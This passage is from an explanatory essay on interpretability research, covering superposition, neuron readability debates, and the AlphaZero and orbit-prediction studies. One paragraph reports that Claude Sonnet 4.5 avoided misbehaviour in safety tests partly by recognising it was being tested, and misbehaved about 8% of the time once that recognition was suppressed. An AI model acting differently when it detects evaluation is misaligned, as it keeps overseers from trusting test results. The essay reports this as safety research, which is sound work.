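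Larger layers have much more room. A layer of 1,000 neurons has only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Two directions picked at random typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the table.

Neuron 1 responds to dogs and, more weakly, to apples and trees. Under superposition, these concepts share a neuron only because they can do so without much interference, and another training run might have grouped them differently. A researcher who looked only at what activates this neuron would then learn almost nothing about how the network works.

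### Unpacking the neurons with a second network

If networks do pack concepts this way, researchers have to unpack them before they can read anything. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of a layer from a larger set of features:

- features: f = max(0, Wx + b)
- copy: x̂ = Df + c
- quantity to minimise: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the features' activations)

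Here x is the list of activations in the layer, and W, b, D and c are learned during training. The first term in the last line measures how far the copy is from the original. The second is a penalty that keeps most features off, and λ sets its strength.

The penalty pushes the autoencoder toward the right directions. In the table, "apple" can be rebuilt from the apple direction alone, with a total activation of 1, or from "dog" and "heart" at 1.62 each, with a total of 3.24. But the same penalty causes an error when a dog and a heart really are present. A single apple feature at 0.62 has a lower total activation than the two correct features at 1 each, so the autoencoder represents the input as a weak apple.

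Early results were promising. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by researchers at Anthropic, studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. A rater scored the neurons on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron did, but many of the autoencoder's features looked clear. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied the method to InceptionV1, where the cat-and-car neuron had been found, and split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

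The method did less well on large models. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different features from the same model. Features were also less precise than their labels suggested. One that researchers had labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no visible connection to religion. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Olah has said that much of what is in a network may be effectively unobservable "dark matter".

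### The V-shape reading

In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, rejected the account he had helped to establish. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, quotes his description of returning to the familiar grid of cat and car images and asking for the first time what single thing the neuron might detect. He quickly concluded that it was a V shape.

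The two readings predict different responses to images of other things. A neuron for cats and cars should ignore a flame, while a neuron for V shapes should respond if the flame is pointed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that 4e:55 responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is good evidence that the neuron detects something more general than cats and cars. But "V shape" may not be the whole description, since it doesn't obviously explain the furry legs and whiskers in the generated images.

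Cammarata also reconsiders the one circuit that *Zoom In* offered as an example of superposition. In that circuit, a car detector feeds into neurons in the next layer that mostly respond to dogs. The 2020 team thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, for later layers to read back out. Cammarata says no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other circuit like it. If so, the example doesn't support superposition, because the network would have no use for a stored concept it never retrieves.

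Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation as an alternative to superposition. On this account, mixed neurons mostly grow by branching from one concept to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, but each step is small. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original design and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they also branched into neighbouring concepts.

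This explanation is risky because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two ideas. "Cat" leads to "pet", "pet carrier" and "car" in three steps. The training history helps guard against this by showing whether the neuron passed through the steps in between. If researchers have only the trained neuron, they could, as a control, mix the examples of two randomly chosen neurons and see how often a judge still finds a common theme.

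Other evidence on superposition is mixed. Artificial networks can certainly use superposition. Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, describes small models built in 2022 in which researchers could trace polysemanticity from its origin. In language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found that early layers stored many features in superposition, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature. Cammarata's arguments about InceptionV1 don't explain away the early-layer result.

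### From 1.7% to 90%

Going by the best-known numbers in this debate, neurons seem to have gone from almost entirely unreadable to almost entirely readable in three years. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started judged 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In 2026, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

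These two figures measure different things. The 2023 project used GPT-4 to describe each neuron and then to predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. The 1.7% are the neurons whose predicted activations matched the real ones with a score above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. The 90% comes from preliminary audits that checked whether a neuron's activations have one main role, allowing for small related offshoots. A neuron can have one main role and still have a description too rough to predict its activations.

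The unit being counted also changed. A neuron in a recent language model multiplies two weighted sums, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls the two signs poles and counts them separately. A neuron that responds to one topic when positive and an unrelated topic when negative therefore counts as two poles with one topic each, rather than one neuron with two unrelated topics.

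| Figure | Model | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons | a written description predicts the neuron's activations well enough |
| about 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL, 500 neurons picked at random | the neuron has one main meaning |
| about 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits | the pole has one main job, with small related offshoots allowed |

The middle row, which Hindustan Times reports, is the most informative comparison because it uses the same network as in 2023, GPT-2 XL. Its weights have not changed, so better tools and a looser standard must account for the whole rise from 1.7% to 70%. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance is not the main concern. No published figure separates the effect of the tools from the effect of the standard.

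Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and led the work on modular addition, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on the threshold, and says he included a number because early readers felt lost without one. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether these neurons have one job depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broad a "job" can be.

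### What a neuron's description can predict

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses stricter tests. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them.

They first tested how many activations matter. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2 before, the model would now give the correct next token about 6% less probability on average. Someone studying a single token can therefore ignore most activations with only a small average increase in loss. The weak activations are different for every token, though, so the result doesn't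 mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless.

They then traced the circuits around each neuron, meaning the earlier neurons that activate it and the later neurons that use its output, and grouped the cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This is a better way to count a neuron's functions than checking whether the examples that activate it look alike, because it depends on how the network uses the neuron. They mention a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

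Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activations token by token, and the researchers put these in place of the real ones. Where the neuron was strongly active, this recovered 73% of the damage that switching it off had caused, measured against the most that could be restored.
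- Agents wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least demanding of these. Random text is rarely about Colorado, so even a vague description such as "American places" would separate most Colorado passages from it. Distinguishing them from passages about Utah would be a harder test. The simulation result is stronger evidence, because the model's own later layers had to use the simulated values. But the simulation left more than a quarter of the restorable damage unrepaired, and the result applies only to strong activations of one neuron at a time. As in the proofs about small networks, errors may build up when descriptions replace many neurons at once.

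*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that neurons are more useful than the field assumed. Neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, which removes one reason for using an autoencoder as a second network. The paper also introduced a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons.

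### Larger models need more neurons per token

The sparsity figures in the Goodfire paper come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss within 2.9%.

The share of neurons needed per token fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which run all their neurons for every token.

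| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Increase in size | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Even if every neuron description were clear, a person reading one per second would need about 79 hours to read those for the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for one token. But in every model family, the number of neurons used grew more slowly than model size. The count also includes all the neurons needed to keep the model's general predictions almost intact, and a circuit for one particular answer can be much smaller.

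The study also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure leaves out the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12%.

Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model processes only the tokens that the model sends to it, so a neuron may look selective because the model has already sorted the text. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The study did not include this check for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

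The counts challenge the hope that a model made of clean parts will be easy to understand as a whole. None of this refutes Cammarata's claim about jobs, because a model can use a great many neurons that each have one job. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test the 90% figure.

### A dictionary is not yet a rule

Nanda's more basic objection would apply even if every label were right. Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active.

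The socks are a joke, but the exclusive-or network shows that the objection is sound. In version A, the first hidden neuron means "at least one input is on" and the second means "both inputs are on". These labels are perfect, since they predict both activations for every input. Yet the output could still be any of several functions, depending on how the output neuron combines the two:

- step(h1 − h2 − 0.5) gives "exactly one input is on".
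- step(h1 − 0.5) gives "at least one input is on".
- step(h2 − 0.5) gives "both inputs are on".
- step(h2 − h1 + 0.5) gives "the inputs are equal".

The two hidden neurons have three possible states (both off, only h1 on, both on), and an output neuron with suitable weights can assign "on" or "off" to these states in any of the eight possible ways. A complete and accurate dictionary of this network is therefore compatible with eight different rules.

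The output weights, which anyone can look up, determine which of the eight is correct. The difficulty in a large model is the number of combinations. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token form about 41 billion pairs, not counting groups of three or more. Most pairs presumably don't matter, but a researcher who wants a guarantee has to show that, and the worst-case proofs suggest that no method will do it quickly for every network.

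Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire go beyond a dictionary by defining a neuron's modes by its connections, which gives some information about how neurons combine. Cammarata, also at Goodfire, compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where understanding one piece limits what its neighbours can be. He suggests that understanding a whole network may therefore be easier than finding one vague concept in it, such as deception. Haiku's addition gives this some support, because labels such as "the sum is near 92" and "the sum ends in 5" made the connections between features much easier to interpret. But the arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B also had readable labels, and nobody has found a short description of their combined effect.

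Rare cases are a problem for both the dictionary and the jigsaw. A loss figure is an average over ordinary text, so it would hardly move if switching off weak activations completely changed the model's behaviour in one passage out of 100,000. The descriptions have a similar limit, because agents develop them from what activates a neuron in the text they have. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire texts, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A dictionary built from ordinary text may not cover those situations, as a rule would.

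### Two laboratories lower their aims

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have both given up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, almost a year before Cammarata's essay. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues write that progress towards complete reverse-engineering had disappointed them, both in their own work and in others'. They list several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders make significant errors, with no sign that these will go away. Networks often compensate when researchers switch off a part, which makes ablations hard to interpret. Existing methods also struggle with long chains of thought and many actions in a row, which are involved in the behaviour that matters most now.

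The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the first half of that year, it tried to improve measures such as how accurately an autoencoder copies a layer, but learned little about whether the technique was useful. It then switched to practical tests, and found that the idea that a classifier built from readable features would work better on unfamiliar data was mostly false. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says the autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

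His main example comes from Anthropic. In safety tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers measured how the model's activations differed between a prompt describing a test and a prompt describing a real user. When they subtracted this difference from its activations during the safety tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without knowing the rules that determine how the model recognises a test and how it then acts.

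In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly tried to understand models fully, by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The work is also more urgent, because models have behaved badly in real incidents that investigators need to explain, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Tools that translate activations into text, such as the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, are proving more tractable, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

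These decisions are some evidence that full recovery is hard, since both teams had worked on it for years and had good reason to want it to succeed. They are weak evidence that it is impossible, because DeepMind's team says it can't rule out success with more time, and both teams chose partly based on what would be useful soon. Most of DeepMind's disappointment also concerned sparse autoencoders, which Goodfire's approach avoids. That difference did not persuade Nanda, whom IBTimes UK quotes as calling Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

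### How much of the opacity is in the observer

Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". For example, one neuron in a recent language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to seemingly random strings in web addresses and to some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But the strings were text in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, and when he decoded them they contained "pr" words. Translating the Bengali gave the same result. In another case, a tool had reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the text before each activation. The neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

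The history of this debate lets us roughly separate the two sources of opacity. Neuron 4e:55 in the published InceptionV1 has had the same weights since before 2020. If it was unreadable then and is readable now, the change was in the people studying it. The same is true of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, except for any improvement in readability that came from the looser standard.

Changing a network's design can make its neurons easier to interpret. Cammarata's team had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He later trained a version of the same size on the same data, with design improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger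 network had several for different kinds, but these neurons did not mix unrelated things. In 2022, Anthropic had similarly reported that a different activation function increased the share of neurons that matched concepts people understand. Part of the original network's opacity therefore came from its design, and looking at the same network in a different way would not have removed that part.

Whether a network is too large to understand depends on both the model and the reader. The number of neurons used per token is a property of the model, but whether 286,000 is too many depends on who is reading them. In the Goodfire paper, AI agents wrote the descriptions and another model judged them, so machines may one day read every neuron in a network too large for any person to get through. That would count as recovery only if the agents also found an account short enough for a person to use,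 if one exists.

At least for single neurons, people often already have the concept and lack only a description of it. Some of the most common neurons Goodfire has found track a feeling or social cue, including one for the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. Most people recognise that feeling as soon as they read the description, even without a word for it.

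## What people could learn from AlphaZero and from a model of planetary orbits

A network that outperforms every person at a task may use concepts that people don't have, in which case familiar labels wouldn't capture what makes it good. Chess is a convenient place to look for such concepts because programs have beaten the best players since the 1990s and there are centuries of written chess knowledge to compare them with. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, then picks a move.

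### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network for concepts that chess players already use. One was whether a player still has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose programmers wrote formulas for features such as king safety. For each concept, they trained a probe, here a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, to reproduce the concept's value on up to 100,000 positions, and then tested it on new ones. They did this for more than a hundred concepts, at every layer and at many points in training.

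Probes can succeed even on networks with random weights, as the film-review experiment with BERT showed. McGrath and colleagues therefore also ran their probes on the untrained network and on the raw board, and many of the concepts were hard to read from either. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that point, it rose quickly from layer to layer over roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers.

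To get closer to what the network uses, the researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning from human concepts alone. When they used only the difference in pieces between the two sides, the best-fitting weights settled after about 128,000 training steps near the values beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. When they used broader concepts, the amount of material mattered first, and king safety and the mobility of the pieces became important only from about 32,000 steps.

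Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and a co-author, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw any of these results. He judged that the version at 16,000 training steps evaluated pieces crudely and that the version at 32,000 evaluated them soundly. Later, stronger versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king. This is still only a correlation, but two independent methods gave the same order in which the concepts appeared.

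AlphaZero's opening play, however, developed differently from that of humans. It began by treating all opening moves as about equally good and then narrowed its choices, while recorded human play began with an overwhelming preference for one first move and gradually became more varied. AlphaZero's preferences also differed between training runs. Experts regard two replies to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez, as about equally good. Two training runs gave one of these replies a probability of about 90%, and two other runs gave nearly the same probability to the alternative.

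Human concepts also describe the network less well towards its output. Accuracy for most concepts levelled off or fell in the later layers, and most of the patterns the researchers found there remain unexplained. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats better at first and then worse. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy in its deeper layers was only 50% to 65%. The later layers may hold concepts that people don't have, or may just turn familiar concepts into a choice of move.

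### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the unfamiliar concepts directly. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another, and assumed that AlphaZero represents it as a direction in its activations. They extracted and filtered the candidates as follows:

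1. They picked positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. What separates these versions is something AlphaZero learned late.
2. For each position they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search liked best and several that it rated worse.
3. They looked for a list of weights, v, that gives the activations z a higher score v·z at each step of the best continuation than at the matching step of the worse ones. Among the lists that do this, they took the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero.
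4. They tested whether a weaker network could learn the concept.
5. They tested whether the concept was new to human play.

The student in the teaching test was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gain came from the concept, not just from having a stronger teacher. The test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

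The novelty test compared about 17,000 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from grandmasters' games. The activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways, with 8,269 in one late layer against 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's v from the main patterns in each set of games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave a smaller error than the grandmasters' patterns, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

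"New" therefore has a rather weak meaning here. A concept counts as new if AlphaZero's games express it better than human games do, when the same network processes both. An idea that grandmasters know well but seldom get to play could still count as new.

One example does look unfamiliar. The grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster had picked. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas without the pawn move White would be losing. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the combination surprised the grandmaster, who had missed it.

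### Teaching the grandmasters

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) names the four grandmasters who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. They first attempted four puzzles per concept without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words or told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

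| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

(The fourth player's published gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.) Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That figure seems too small, because thirteen whole-number changes that average 0.85, with eight rises and two falls, must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be more than luck, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the paper suggests.

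A bigger problem is that the human experiment had no control group, although the experiment with the weaker network did. A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have shown whether the specific concepts mattered. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, but they think this is less likely with players at this level, who look for such moves anyway. They also note that puzzles vary in difficulty and that players may overthink, and they call the study a proof of concept.

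### Having the skill without the rule

If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they gained the skill of finding AlphaZero's move more often in new positions. But the study didn't produce a stated rule that another person could follow. The players praised particular moves and explained what those moves did. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. They linked the concept behind the bishop manoeuvre to human concepts such as the space a player controls, but a player would learn little from this about when to use the manoeuvre.

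People have many skills of this kind. Most people can recognise a friend's walk but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick out the friend. A grandmaster who absorbs a concept from examples may store it the same way, in which case the knowledge has moved from an opaque network to a person who can't explain it.

To test whether the grandmasters gained more than skill, researchers could ask them to write down what they had learned and give the text to equally strong players who had not seen the puzzles. If those players also improved, the text would contain at least part of the rule.

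The difference matters more outside chess. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a book excerpt in which the journalist Grace Huckins discusses the grandmaster study. Huckins points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with methods they couldn't fully explain to their peers. Been Kim, who co-wrote the study, wants people to keep the satisfaction of deep understanding, which a skill without a rule might only partly provide.

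### A network that predicts orbits

Nobody has a correct theory of chess strategy to compare with AlphaZero's. For the motion of planets there is one. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law answers many questions that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as how hard the sun pulls on a planet.

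Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the law of gravity that Newton used to explain them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

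To test whether the network had also learned Newton's law, the researchers trained it further on a few true forces and had it predict the others. A network that already represented the masses, distances and velocities in Newton's theory should need only a few examples. In one test, they gave it the force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. As a control, they used a very simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar examples. This method did well, so the examples contained enough information.

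In a larger test, the researchers trained the network on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. Five random samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. For the control, symbolic regression found Newton's law every time.

| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant) | What happens as the distance r grows |
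|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² | falls to a quarter each time r doubles |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | tends to grow, with sharp swings |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | nothing |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | nothing |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | rises and falls repeatedly |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | nothing |

### Testing what a network finds easy to learn

The force test is one case of a more general method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. The method is easiest to follow in their study of the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, and wanted to know whether the networks kept track of the board.

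The researchers invented 100 artificial tasks, each of which randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to every board position. For each task, they trained a copy of the network on 100 examples and looked at its answers for other games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that generalises by board should give those sequences the same answer in every task. It should also often give different answers for different boards. The researchers scored both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

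The transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, almost exactly what a network of the same design scored with no training on Othello games. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while the untrained network scored 0.84. Four other types of network gained on one measure from their Othello training and lost on the other. Yet all of them predicted a legal move about 90% of the time or more.

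Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. That is enough to predict legal moves, which is all the original training rewarded.

For the orbits, the artificial tasks were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it relies on task-specific heuristics, like those in the "bag of heuristics" account of arithmetic.

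### What the orbit experiment leaves open

One objection is that the network could not have learned some of the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a network given only paths can't work it out, and Newton's formula requires it. The researchers designed their tests to avoid most of this problem. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which cancels the masses and leaves only the direction and the distance. In the larger test, they supplied two true forces from every system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion. The formula they recovered from it was m₁/eʳ, in which the force at least weakens with distance, but this is still not Newton's law.

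The five formulas are weaker evidence than they look in the table. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even if no formula fits well. If the network's force predictions were simply bad, the program would produce a different odd formula for each sample, and the network might not contain five "laws". The control shows that the program finds Newton's law when the predictions follow it, but not that the strange formulas describe anything the network does.

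The test also measures how the network learns a new task, which may differ from how it predicts orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet moved in an exact ellipse. A network that had learned to continue ellipses would predict almost perfectly without representing force. It would have learned a real and fairly simple rule, much like Kepler's, but might still do badly on questions about force. Vafa and colleagues say that their method can only compare a network with a theory proposed in advance, and they leave finding the network's own theory to later work.

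The experiment shows that near-perfect prediction doesn't prove a network has learned the law people use. Networks may still be able to learn it. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier research in which a network recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, but people had already supplied much of the theory by building Newton's laws of motion into the network's design.

### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

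In the early 1900s a horse called Hans became famous in Berlin for tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans could do this only when he could see someone who knew the answer. The horse stopped tapping in response to small movements that the person made unconsciously. Researchers now use the name "Clever Hans" for networks that succeed by relying on an irrelevant cue, as Pomerleau's steering network did with the grass.

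Boge worries about the opposite case. Suppose Pfungst had ruled out every cue and Hans had kept getting the sums right by a method nobody could identify. Boge calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem. He argues that networks can develop internal structures that function as concepts do in human reasoning, and that some of these may respond to real features of the data that researchers don't know about. Science could then become more successful while scientists understand less and less.

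Particle physics offers a possible example. In 2014 Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained deep networks to pick out simulated collisions that had produced a new particle. Physicists had designed quantities that make these collisions easier to spot. A deep network that received only these quantities scored 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A network that received only the basic measurements scored 0.88, and adding the physicists' quantities barely improved it. The network had apparently extracted the information in those quantities from the measurements, along with useful information that the quantities lacked.

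AlphaZero seems to be a fairly clear Actually Smart Hans, since its moves win games against opponents who give it no hints. The orbit network is harder to classify, because its predictions are accurate and it has no irrelevant cue to exploit, but its success doesn't carry over to closely related questions. In both cases, researchers needed further experiments to find this out, because performance on the original task looked equally impressive.

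### Whether an opaque network can explain anything

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that opacity matters less for science than people assume. In her view, the limit on understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. If doctors have good independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, a network that classifies photographs of moles can help them understand the disease even if they can't follow the network's calculations.

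Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that this holds only for a weak kind of understanding. Someone with explanatory understanding can say why something happens. They argue that this takes more than a network that predicts it, because the person must also understand how the network arrives at its predictions.

The orbit network example supports Räz and Beisbart's view. There is very strong evidence that the network's predictions match the simulated planets, but someone who had only those predictions would not learn why planets move in ellipses. Sullivan could answer that the relevant evidence concerns what the predictions depend on, not just whether they are right. Researchers would have to learn a good deal about the network's rule to get that evidence, though, so the two positions may be closer in practice than they sound.

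The physicist Mario Krenn has a similar concern about his own field. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. It would transform science, but they think scientists would still want to know how it made its predictions. According to Newsroom America, Krenn expects that computers will, probably soon, produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He finds this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, and he calls the prospect a "dystopia of future science". He proposes building tools, possibly AI-based themselves, that break such solutions into manageable chunks.

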